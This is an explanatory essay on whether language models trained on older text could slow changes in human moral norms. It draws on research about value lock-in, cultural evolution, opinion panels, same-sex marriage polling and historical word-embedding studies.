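# Could language models trained on past text slow human moral change?

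## The question and the chain of claims behind it

Language models learn to predict text from a very large body of existing writing, and developers then adapt them to answer questions. People ask them moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, what a grown child owes an ageing parent, or whether eating meat is wrong. Because the writing a model learns from is always older than the conversations people have with it, several researchers have suggested that heavy use of these models could hold moral norms in place or slow their change. This idea is often called "value lock-in", a term that also covers some much more drastic possibilities.

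American opinion on same-sex marriage is a convenient test case because it changed a lot within living memory and pollsters tracked it closely. Gallup (2026) reports that 27% of adults in 1996 thought the law should recognise such marriages as valid. The figure was 42% in May 2004, 53% in May 2011, 60% in May 2015 and 71% in 2022 and 2023. It has fallen in every annual poll since then, to 65% in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the views of Democrats and independents have stayed largely stable, while only 37% of Republicans now favour legal recognition.

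Suppose a company had released a chat assistant in 2004, trained on writing from the preceding decades, and much of the country had started asking it for advice. Most of that writing assumed that a marriage joins a man and a woman. A mother whose son had just told her he was gay might have got an answer that reflected this assumption, when she would otherwise have talked to a friend. Millions of such answers might have kept support for same-sex marriage near 42% for longer. But the same writing also included long arguments for same-sex marriage by people who cared about it, and the assistant could have presented those arguments to readers who had never met them. The company might also have trained the assistant to take no side, or replaced it within a year or two.

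With a later training cutoff, the political direction of the effect reverses. An assistant trained on text up to 2023, when support peaked, might have slowed the later decline to 65%. A "conservative" influence here means one that holds norms where they are, whichever party favors them.

### How a language model is made

Developers begin by collecting text: web pages, books, articles, forum posts. They cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an automatic procedure adjusts those numbers to reduce the quantity

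$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really came next in the text. The sum is large when the model gave low probability to what the author wrote. It is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so if nine writers in ten continue a certain kind of sentence one way, the best-fitting model gives that continuation a probability of about 0.9 and leaves 0.1 for the rest.

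Training a language model to predict the next word does not separate facts from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) explains that the probability of the next word depends implicitly on the values that guided the people who wrote the training text.

The collection of text stops at a date called the training cutoff, and most of the text is older than that, some of it by decades. The model then goes through post-training, in which people write sample answers and rate the model's own, developers write down principles, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards the kinds of answer that score well. Values enter a second time at this stage, from present-day raters and companies.

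Developers usually release a model some months after its training cutoff. The model then stays in service for months or years, and what it learned stays fixed unless the developer trains it further. Many assistants can search the web, which brings newer text into a single conversation but doesn't change the underlying model. Eventually the developer replaces the model with one that has a later cutoff, and the new model's training text may include material that people wrote with the old model's help.

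### Five claims that can each fail

The worry needs several separate things to be true.

1. Written text trails living norms. The stock of training text must reflect, on balance, an earlier moral outlook than the one people now hold. This fails wherever the people who write most are ahead of everyone else.
2. Models absorb the norms in that text. This fails if a model picks up the whole range of views without leaning towards the older ones, or if recent writing counts for more than its share.
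3. Models still express those norms after post-training. Raters and written principles could replace the inherited outlook with a newer one, or with a studied neutrality.
4. Users move towards what models express. People may ignore moral advice from a machine, argue with it, or ask it only about spreadsheets.
5. The resulting text feeds later models. Developers could filter out model-written text, or fresh human writing could swamp it.

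There are at least plausible arguments that models absorb assumptions from their training text and that they influence their users' moral views. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) observes that models learn assumptions buried in metaphors, idioms and narrative conventions, whether or not anyone intended it. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) suggests that people may see a model as neutral and so listen to moral arguments from it that they would resist from a political opponent. If the model applies the same principles in every conversation, its users' own inclinations may gradually shift.

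Even without any recycling of text, a model that had learned only from human writing could slow moral change somewhat by pulling its users towards an older outlook for as long as they kept consulting it. Recycling adds a feedback loop, because the users' own writing then leans towards the model's outlook and the next model learns from that writing. The argument depends more on the other four claims. For instance, if the values in training text are ahead of the population's, the model will speed up change even if the later claims hold.

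### Where the idea came from

The worry entered the literature on language models with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a critique of the push towards ever larger models. Bender and colleagues argue that social movements work partly by changing language, and that a technology that relies on text from before the change "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings", which they call "value-lock". For example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and went back to create or update articles on earlier incidents. A model trained before that editing would have learned the older record. They add that movements the press ignores may never reach the training data, and that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain often enough to keep up.

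The point about cost is out of date. The leading developers now release new models within months of one another, though a new release does not always involve a new round of pretraining. The rest is argument. The paper does not measure how old any model's values were, and some of its own evidence points the other way. Bender and colleagues note that internet data overrepresents younger users. OpenAI built the training set for its model GPT-2 from pages linked on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 64% of Reddit's American users were between 18 and 29. Young adults are also the age group most supportive of same-sex marriage. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 78% of adults under 35 supported legal recognition, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. Text written mostly by people in their twenties would therefore overstate support for it. However, the filter for one large web collection removed every page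 containing any of about 400 listed words, mostly sexual ones, and Bender and colleagues expect this to have reduced the amount of writing from LGBTQ communities. They did not estimate which effect was larger.

Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, reached a similar conclusion that same spring by considering machines with explicit moral values built in, such as a self-driving car that must choose whom to hit. They argue that people prefer machines whose judgements match their own, so manufacturers will tend to encode the prevailing consensus. This would slow moral change even if people only sometimes took guidance from a machine when they might have listened to a person pressing for change. The argument carries over easily to chat assistants. An assistant could have this effect without persuading anyone, if it takes the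 place of a friend or campaigner who would have. Kenward and Sinclair support their argument with psychological research on reliance and an analogy with English employment law, where rules from the age of "master and servant" outlived their purpose.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, gave a fuller statement in December 2021. Their paper, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, catalogued 21 risks and discussed lock-in under exclusionary norms, meaning categories that leave some people out. English speakers once called any doctor or lawyer "he" by default and now also use "she" or "they"; "queer" was a slur before the people it targeted reclaimed it. They argue that a model that fixes the usage of one moment in place may make such shifts harder. They also describe the feedback loop in which models repeat certain norms, people adopt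 them in their own language, and the norms become more prominent in the next models' training data.

Weidinger and colleagues label exclusionary norms an "observed" risk, but the label applies to the general problem, such as a model defining a family as a married man and woman with children, rather than to lock-in. The closest thing to data on lock-in is a result they cite from other researchers, who found that models predicted text less well when it came from a later period than their training data. Updating the models helped, but making them bigger did not. This result concerns word prediction, and a model can fail to predict the names of new ministers and products without reflecting outdated moral views.

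They also propose that a model could be more conformist than its sources. If a system always outputs the single most probable next word, a view that takes up 60% of the relevant text could end up in nearly all of the answers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out that current systems generally don't do this, because the output would be predictable and dull. Instead, they pick at random from the more likely words, so minority views can still appear. Post-training can narrow the range again.

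The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill uses nearly the same phrase for something far larger. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) describes a "Value Lock-In view", on which some future technology will let the agents alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. He associates it with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about artificial intelligence that surpasses human ability. His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* brought the term to a wide audience. It defines value lock-in as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist "for an extremely long time" (quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*). In the book's main scenario, a group with enough power could build AI systems that share its goals and leave them to enforce those goals for good, because software can be copied exactly and does not age. That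 group would be acting deliberately, whereas Bender and Weidinger describe an unintended by-product of training on old text.

In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill's version confuses two processes, a takeover by one immortal power and a slow competition that leaves the fittest values most common. He adds that lasting a long time does not keep values stable, since cities and firms outlive their members and their values still change. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that MacAskill gives no measure of how easily a society's values can change at a given time.

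None of the others measured the effect they described either. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) later tried to, using a mathematical model, simulations and real chat logs. Conceptual diversity in the logs fell when new model versions were released, which the study counts as partial support. But a narrower range of concepts does not by itself show that moral change has slowed.

Most of these writers were worried about progress. Bender and colleagues write of "less-inclusive" understandings, and Weidinger and colleagues of foreclosing "societal progress". Moral change is broader and includes any shift over time in what a population holds to be right, wrong, permitted or owed. Calling a shift progress requires a standard. Kenward and Sinclair hold that values improve if they change behaviour in ways that make catastrophic, large-scale suffering substantially less likely, without a corresponding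 rise in human rights violations. They offer this as one sufficient condition among possible others, and it is of little use for judging marriage law. The rise in support for same-sex marriage up to 2022 and the fall since 2023 are both moral change, but hardly anyone would call both progress. An influence that holds norms in place would have resisted both. Whether that is bad is a separate question, and the answer depends on the direction norms would otherwise have taken.

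### Lag, pace and lock-in

"Holding norms back" can mean three things, and the early statements do not keep them separate. The marriage figures illustrate the differences. Support rose by 44 points from 1996 to 2022, an average of about 1.7 points a year.

A constant two-year lag shifts the whole curve to the right. Support in 2022 is about 68% instead of 71%, and it reaches 71% in 2024. The population is always two years behind where it would have been, but its values change as fast as before. The delay does real harm to the people who wanted to marry in those two years, but it does not grow.

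A slower pace of change is more serious than a fixed delay. At half the speed, support in 2022 is 49%, and it does not reach 71% until 2048. The gap widens every year for as long as the influence lasts. Over a short period the two cases are hard to tell apart, because a population that is still falling two years behind also moves more slowly while the gap opens. The difference shows later, because the pace recovers only if the delay is fixed. Whether it recovers depends on how strongly models influence people's views and how often developers update the models.

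Lock-in is a claim about which futures remain possible. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values; afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. MacAskill acknowledges that there is no sharp line between this and other cases where early events shape later ones. By this definition, a society can change slowly without being locked in, as long as many outcomes remain possible, and it can be locked in while still changing if all the changes follow a fixed course.

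A temporary hold could in principle become permanent. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for ten years, then use that time to secure twenty more, and then forty. He calls the threshold "lock-in escape velocity". These leaders are trying to stay in power, whereas a language model that merely reflects old text has no such aim, and its developer will replace it. For slower change to lead to permanent lock-in by this route, there would need to be a further reason for each new model to reproduce old norms more strongly than the last, or for someone with power to choose to keep those norms in place.

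## How moral norms change in human populations

Any effect of language models on moral change would come on top of the ways people already learn right and wrong from each other. The theory of cultural evolution describes those ways mathematically. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the modern theory to two books, one by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) and one by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985). In this theory, people hold different versions of a norm (variation) and pass them on by teaching and imitation (transmission). Some versions attract more learners than others and become more common (selection). "Evolution" here does not mean improvement. Social scientists of the early twentieth century dropped evolutionary ideas partly because they wrongly thought those ideas implied inevitable progress through fixed stages.

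### Learning from parents, elders and peers

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman distinguished learning from parents (vertical transmission), from other adults such as teachers and clergy (oblique) and from peers (horizontal). The route affects how fast a norm can spread. A norm that passes only from parent to child can spread no faster than its holders have children, while one that passes between friends can spread through a school in a term.

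The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) discusses the fall in Italian birth rates in the nineteenth century, from about five children per woman. If daughters had learned family size only from their mothers, a preference for small families should have become less common, because women with few children had few daughters to teach. The preference spread anyway, so women must have been learning it from people other than their mothers.

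The speed of moral change also depends on the ratio of teachers to learners. In Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's theory, a population changes slowly when many elders press the same norm on each child. It can change quickly, and become more uniform, when one teacher reaches many people, and a chat assistant would be an extreme example of such a teacher.

### Copying the majority

Learners also have to choose between the versions of a norm they encounter. If 70% of the people a learner observes hold a norm, an unbiased learner adopts it with a probability of 70%, while a conformist learner adopts it with a higher probability, as *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* explains. Researchers call this bias toward the majority conformist transmission.

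In Boyd and Richerson's model of it, each learner looks at three people chosen at random. If all three agree, the learner copies them. If two of the three hold the norm, the learner adopts it with probability (2 + D)/3, where D is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. If only one holds it, the probability is (1 − D)/3. Let p be the share of the population that holds the norm now. The share after one round of learning is then

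$$p' = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)\,\frac{2+D}{3} + 3p(1-p)^2\,\frac{1-D}{3}$$

which simplifies to

$$p' = p + D\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The factor 2p − 1 is negative when less than half the population holds the norm, so minorities shrink and majorities grow. With p = 0.2 and D = 0.3, the change is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.029, and the share falls from 20% to about 17.1%. After five rounds it is about 7%, and after ten it is below 2%. This requires only mild conformity, since D = 0.3 means that a learner who sees two of three people holding a view adopts it 77% of the time instead of 67%.

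A single conformity coefficient, D, is probably too simple. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* gives the example of parents who might choose the name Mary if it is slightly more popular than the alternatives, but would probably conform less strongly if 80% of the people they met were called Mary.

Experiments suggest that people do conform, but conformity is hard to identify from population data alone. In simulations, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016, *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*) found that the S-shaped curve many researchers had treated as evidence of conformity can appear without it. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* argues that neighbouring groups stay different because their norms are reinforced, as with the Old Order Amish, who live close to other Americans but still do without electricity.

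### How a minority norm wins

If conformity were the only force, no majority norm would ever fall. A minority norm can overcome it if people find the norm more attractive for some other reason, for instance because it pays better or has more convincing arguments behind it. A simple way to include this is to add an advantage s to the rule:

$$p' = p + p(1-p)\,[D(2p-1) + s]$$

The minority norm now grows whenever s is larger than D(1 − 2p). With D = 0.3 and s = 0.15, the norm shrinks if it starts below 25% of the population and takes over if it starts above. So a norm can fail several times and then spread through a population, even if the arguments for it haven't improved. If s is larger than D, the norm can grow from a handful of people.

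*Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures* (2018) models a similar balance between how much a norm benefits its holder and whether that holder is in the majority. It adds that norms are stricter in cultures that have faced more serious threats.

People also copy those they admire, which researchers call prestige bias. If a fifth of a town holds a new norm, but that fifth includes half of the people others admire, learners who copy only admired people encounter the new norm as often as the old one. The same bias helps preserve an old norm when the admired people hold it.

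A minority may also win by refusing to give way. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random, showed both the same picture of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a rival name.

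In five groups the confederates made up at most 21% of the members, and the rival name failed each time, with only about 6% of the other participants using it by the end. In the other five they made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the group adopted the rival name every time. Two groups with opposite outcomes differed by only one confederate.

The researchers explain the jump with a mathematical model in which each person picks the name that would have earned the most with recent partners. People therefore keep using the old name until the rival is common enough in their memories. With the memory length that best fitted the participants (about 12 interactions), the threshold in a large population is 24.3%. It is higher when people remember further back, but stays well below half.

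Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to be universal. Earlier simulations had suggested 10%, and studies of women in leadership had suggested 30% or even 40%. More importantly, participants had no moral stake in what to call a face, and the payments strongly favoured agreement, whereas neighbours can disagree about marriage for decades without losing money. The researchers also modelled people biased towards the established name and found that the minority needed to be only marginally larger, but they did not test this on people with real convictions.

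### Changed minds and new generations

A population's average opinion can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place, which is called cohort replacement. These processes happen at different speeds and have different implications for anyone hoping to influence adults.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wrote them as two rival equations for a person's answer to the same survey question over the years:

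$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it} \qquad \text{or} \qquad y_{it} = U_i + v_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is person i's answer at time t, and $v_{it}$ is whatever affects it at that moment. In the first equation, each influence carries over into the next answer, so changes last. In the second, the person always drifts back to a settled disposition $U_i$. Three interviews are enough to compare the two equations. The first and second answers should predict the third equally well if people have settled dispositions, whereas the second should predict it better if people update.

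They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed the same adults three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If these changes were only noise or passing moods, about half of the 257 should have kept the new answer at the third interview. Instead, 147 did, about 18 more than expected, or less than 1% of the sample. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and no question showed it in more than 5% of people.

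*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) found a stronger result with a second method. It analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these sets and a model of updating in 16%, while the rest were unclear.

Adults do change some of their views and habits. The 2020 study found lasting change in answers to all six questions about gay rights, in party membership, and in several habits, such as churchgoing. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that belonging to a group helps a change last. On some questions, including whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, the study found lasting change only among people aged 30 or under. On a few others, older adults were more likely than younger ones to change their views. One of these was whether ageing parents should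 live with their children, perhaps because the question now affected older adults directly.

People could be changing their minds more than these results first suggest. The 2020 method cannot detect a shift that moves everyone by the same amount. The later method can, and most questions looked consistent with no overall movement within four years, but four years is a short time. If 1% of adults permanently changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move by ten points in twenty years, which is faster than most moral attitudes change.

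In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) uses six longer-running panels to argue that lasting change remains possible alongside early imprinting. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement over lasting change to researchers having asked whether adults change rather than how much. A later version of that paper still describes low rates of lasting change in adulthood as the general finding.

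### The case of same-sex marriage

Attitudes to same-sex marriage are unusual in how fast they moved. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, compared 483 attitudes in the General Social Survey. Support for a right to same-sex marriage rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, or 1.76 points a year on a fitted line. The median attitude moved 0.24 points a year, and 95% moved less than 0.97. Support in Gallup's poll, which asks a different question, rose at almost the same pace as in Rosenfeld's data. Gallup's figures show no sudden jump like the one in the naming experiment. Support grew by between 1.6 and 1.9 points a year in each stretch from 1996 to 2004, 2011, 2015 and 2022. (Supporters are not the same as committed campaigners, so this doesn't rule out a tipping point among activists.)

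For the split between changed minds and new generations, the best evidence comes from a related question with a longer record: whether sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all". The share agreeing rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, estimated how acceptance varied with the year of the survey and with people's year of birth. Multiplying the survey-year effect by the length of the period gives the change within cohorts. Multiplying the birth-year effect by the shift in the average year of birth gives the contribution of cohort replacement. In percentage points, they found:

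| Period | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Over the whole period, change within cohorts accounts for about 58% of the rise in acceptance and cohort replacement for 37%. These shares do not add up exactly to the observed change, and the method cannot fully separate either from the effects of ageing. Acceptance barely moved before 1991 (first row) because the arrival of younger, more accepting cohorts roughly offset falling acceptance within existing ones. Even when acceptance rose fastest, replacement added only about half a point a year, compared with 1.3 points from change within cohorts.

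Pew's surveys also show that support for same-sex marriage rose in every generation. According to The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, support rose from 17% in 2003 to 31% in 2013 among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51% to 70% among those born after 1980. About a third of those who told Pew they had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone who was gay.

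Rosenfeld also stresses personal contact. Many gay men and lesbians came out in the 1990s, often to people who had known and liked them for years, and the share of Americans who knew they had a gay friend rose sharply. The other main explanation he considers is leadership. Almost every prominent politician had been hostile or silent until Bill Clinton made promises on gay rights in his 1992 presidential campaign. The share of Americans calling gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993. The timing fits prestige bias, but it does not prove that Clinton caused the drop. Contact is also hard to interpret, because people are more likely to come out to friends they expect to be kind about it. Lee and Mutz, in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, note that scholars know much about who supports same-sex marriage but have little evidence about what changed people's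 views.

Support for same-sex marriage has fallen since 2023 about as fast as it rose, at two points a year. Younger adults are still more supportive than older ones, so cohort replacement should have pushed support up. The fall must therefore have come mainly from people changing their answers. Gallup found that support fell 18 points among Republicans and six among independents between 2022 and 2026. Some of the Republican drop could reflect people changing party, but that would not explain the fall in overall support. PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) also reports a dip since 2022, though most Americans still favour same-sex marriage.

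### Why some positions gain ground

Eriksson and Strimling (2015), in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, try to explain why opinion on many moral issues moves in the direction it does. They begin with a finding from moral psychology that liberals judge right and wrong mostly by harm and fairness, while conservatives give equal weight to harm, fairness, authority, loyalty and purity. An argument about harm or fairness can therefore persuade almost anyone, while an argument about purity persuades mainly conservatives.

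A made-up town shows how this could move opinion. Half of its liberals and half of its conservatives support same-sex marriage. Each year everyone hears one argument from a randomly chosen resident defending their own position. Supporters argue from fairness, and opponents argue from authority and purity. An argument against the listener's position has a 10% chance of changing the listener's mind, but only if it appeals to something the listener cares about. In the first year 5% of liberal opponents switch and no liberal supporters do, so liberal support rises from 50% to 52.5%. Conservatives switch equally in both directions, so their support stays at 50%. But the town now has more supporters than opponents, so in the second year conservatives hear slightly more arguments in favour than against, and their support begins to rise too.

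The account predicts that positions with a clear advantage in arguments about harm and fairness will gain support in both camps, and faster when the advantage is larger. In the terms used earlier, the quality of the arguments determines s. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues found that this advantage was strongly related to a position's long-term success in American surveys. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, which describes a study of 74 issues, gives same-sex marriage as an example of fast change. Opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography changes more slowly because both sides have strong arguments. Abortion also fits the account, since both sides can appeal to harm. In Rosenfeld's figures, 48.9% of Americans in 1972 and 43.9% in 2016 thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should have access to a legal abortion.

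People may rate an argument as being about fairness because they already agree with its conclusion. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) found broad agreement between populations on which arguments belong to which position, which makes this bias less likely. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested the persuasion step directly by giving 375 people moral arguments on nine issues, and reported support for it.

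The account explains the timing of change less well. The fairness argument for gay rights was available in the 1980s, when existing cohorts were becoming less accepting, and it did not get weaker in 2023. An explanation of either period must also include who was making the arguments and who was listening. The account also leaves open whether the positions that win are right.

### What this means for a new adviser

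People who first consult an adviser at fifty have mostly settled views, unlike fifteen-year-olds. If the panel studies are right, an adviser would have its largest lasting effect on teenagers and young adults. The population average would shift slowly, as those users replaced older people, so polls of all adults might show little change for a decade or more. Older users would be more open to influence than usual on issues under active public dispute, as gay rights were, and on questions that become pressing late in life, such as caring for a parent.

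The effect would also depend on which views the adviser passed on. An adviser that presented each view about as often as people hold it would not, by itself, favour the majority. One that always gave the most common view, as Weidinger and colleagues feared, would win no converts for a norm with 20% support. An adviser could speed up change if it brought a minority's arguments about harm or fairness to people who would not otherwise hear them. But a large part of the change on same-sex marriage seems to have come from people knowing a gay friend or relative. Kenward and Sinclair's concern about machines displacing human influence would therefore apply even to an adviser that presented the arguments well.

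## What dated collections of text show about moral change

The worry about language models starts from the claim that written text lags behind the norms people currently hold. To test this claim, researchers need a diachronic corpus, a collection of dated texts spanning many years. Two of the most widely used in English are Google Books, with about 850 billion words published between 1800 and 1999, and the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA). COHA is about two thousand times smaller, but its compilers kept the balance of fiction and non-fiction steady from decade to decade.

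### From word counts to word vectors

The simplest measure is how often moral words such as "good" and "evil" appear per million words in each decade. Over the twentieth century, words for morality in general became much rarer until about 1980 and then rebounded sharply. These counts measure how much people wrote about morality, but not what they approved of. The word lists are also crude. The Moral Foundations Dictionary, a standard list, classes "war" as a virtue word because it is associated with loyalty. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues reclassified "war" as negative and dropped words such as "mother", "clean" and "order", which people mostly use without moral meaning.

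A researcher who wants to learn what writers thought of divorce has to look at the words around "divorce". A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects which words appear near it. *Speciesism in everyday language* describes a common way to produce the vectors. A program removes a word from a passage, and a neural network predicts it from the words on either side. Training adjusts the vectors to make correct predictions more likely, so words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Researchers can train a separate set of vectors on each decade's text and see how a word's surroundings have changed.

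The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The formula multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* explains that the result runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

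Real vectors often have 300 entries, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the first entry records how often "divorce" appears near positive moral words, such as "honest", and the second how often it appears near negative ones, such as "sinful". The positive direction is (1, 0) and the negative direction is (0, 1). In the 1900s the vector for "divorce" is (3, 4), which has length 5. Its cosine is 3/5 = 0.6 with the positive direction and 4/5 = 0.8 with the negative one. Its moral score is the first cosine minus the second, or −0.2. By the 1990s the vector is (12, 5), which has length 13. The cosines are now 0.92 and 0.38, and the score is +0.54. "Divorce" appears near negative words slightly more often than before because writers mention it more, but it now appears near positive words more often than negative ones.

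### A century of stereotypes

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, checked vectors like these against facts about American society. They used a separate set of vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990. For each occupation, they calculated the difference between its distance from words for women, such as "she", and its distance from words for men. They used straight-line distance, which gives almost the same results as the cosine. They then compared these differences with the census share of women in each occupation.

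In every decade, the names of occupations with a larger share of women were closer to the words for women. A single line fitted to all the decades explained only 24% of the variation. Adding a separate term for each year raised this only to 30%, so a given closeness score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in any decade. As women entered these occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average score shifted toward the words for women.

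However, in every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the words for men. A lag could produce that pattern, because writers who still pictured the workforce of twenty years earlier would underestimate the number of women, but a stereotype that never changed would produce it too.

To compare text with attitudes rather than job shares, Garg and colleagues used surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Princeton students chose the traits they thought typical of various ethnic groups. They compared the students' answers about Chinese people with how close the same traits were to common Chinese surnames in the text of the time. The survey scores explained about 15% of the variation in the text scores. Changes in the survey scores between 1933 and 1969 explained 47% of the variation in changes in the text scores. This is some evidence that print and stated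 attitudes moved together. But it comes from at most 15 traits and from students at one university, and the surveys used to measure change were 36 years apart, so a ten-year delay could easily go unnoticed.

The adjectives writers associated with women changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other neighbouring decades. "Hysterical" was among the five words most associated with women in 1920 and outside the top hundred by 1990. On this subject, print doesn't seem to have been a generation behind social change. But words for competence, such as "logical", became more associated with women so gradually after 1960 that they would have become gender-neutral only a little after 2020.

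### Two centuries of books

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, studied text going back to 1800 and found much less change in attitude. They looked at 14 groups, including Black, Irish, old, fat and poor people. For each decade, they measured how strongly writers associated each group with several hundred traits, relative to a comparison group (white people for Black people, rich for poor). They then averaged present-day ratings of how positive or negative each group's top traits were.

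The traits changed quickly. On average, only 34% of a group's top ten traits in one decade were still in its top ten in the next. But their tone changed little, with no significant trend over two hundred years for nine of the 14 groups. The traits associated with fat, Native American, Asian and young people became less positive, and only those associated with poor people became more positive. No negative portrayal turned positive. For example, the top traits for Black people included "lonely" in 1800 and "untidy" in 1950.

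The Princeton surveys show a large change over a shorter period. In 1933, 75% of students called Black Americans lazy and 84% called them superstitious. When other researchers repeated the surveys in 2000–2007, the figures were 11% and 3%.

Books could simply be far behind the students. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest instead that the students had become unwilling to express negative stereotypes, while indirect associations in text still revealed them. They also note that a trend over two centuries may smooth over change that happened in a few decades. One of their own measures did move. The correlation between the traits associated with white people and those associated with Black people rose from 0.42 in 1900 to 0.73 in 1990, so writers were describing the two groups in more similar terms. (The growing overlap between groups was less consistent when they repeated the analysis in COHA.)

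Other studies of books also find that details change while the broader pattern stays stable. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* found no meaningful trend in average negativity towards 58 stigmatised groups, even though it measured the tone of words separately for each decade. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans found that the markers of social class kept shifting through the twentieth century, while the basic dimensions along which writers understood class changed little.

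The results on Asian people show how much findings depend on the method. Garg and colleagues report that "barbaric", "monstrous" and "hateful" were among the adjectives most associated with Asian people in 1910, and that "passive" and "sensitive" had replaced such words by 1990. Hostility seems to have faded by this measure, but the other study found that the tone became less positive. Garg and colleagues started in 1910 and identified Asian people by surname, whereas the other study started in 1800 and used names for the group. Neither study directly measured what Americans thought.

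### Reconstructing moral judgements

A stereotype is a belief about what people are like, while a moral norm concerns what they may or must do. Researchers can get closer to norms by checking whether a word's vector is nearer to moral words than to neutral ones, and then whether it is nearer to virtues or vices. Ramezani and colleagues object that methods based only on patterns in text have no psychological theory behind them. They started instead from word associations, in which people read a word such as "smoking" and give the first words that come to mind.

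Suppose people give T responses to a word, of which M are moral terms, P of them positive and N negative. Then

$$\text{relevance}=\frac{M}{T},\qquad \text{polarity}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{P-N}{2T}$$

If 30 of 100 responses to "smoking" were moral terms, 5 positive and 25 negative, its relevance would be 0.30 and its polarity 0.40, below the neutral 0.5.

Because nobody collected such responses in the 1880s, Ramezani and colleagues trained a neural network to predict present-day scores from text of the 2000s, using each word's neighbours and typical contexts. They then applied the network to every earlier decade back to the 1850s, which gave them moral histories for more than 20,000 concepts. On present-day words kept out of training, its predictions correlated at about 0.67 with the real scores. Over the period, diseases became more morally relevant, while supernatural beings such as gods and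 devils became less so. Countries and peoples became slightly more morally relevant, and their polarity slightly more negative, when they were at war.

The method assumes that the relation between text and moral judgement in the 2000s also held in the 1850s. It may also apply modern meanings to older text, because the network gets its information about contexts from BERT, a language model trained mostly on modern writing. The scores can also reflect things other than moral judgement. When a product's polarity fell in the *New York Times*, its price tended to rise, although earlier experiments had found that people will pay less for things they consider immoral. Some articles discussed rising prices in moral terms, so a low score for petrol, for example, may sometimes reflect a rise in its price.

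### How a corpus can mislead

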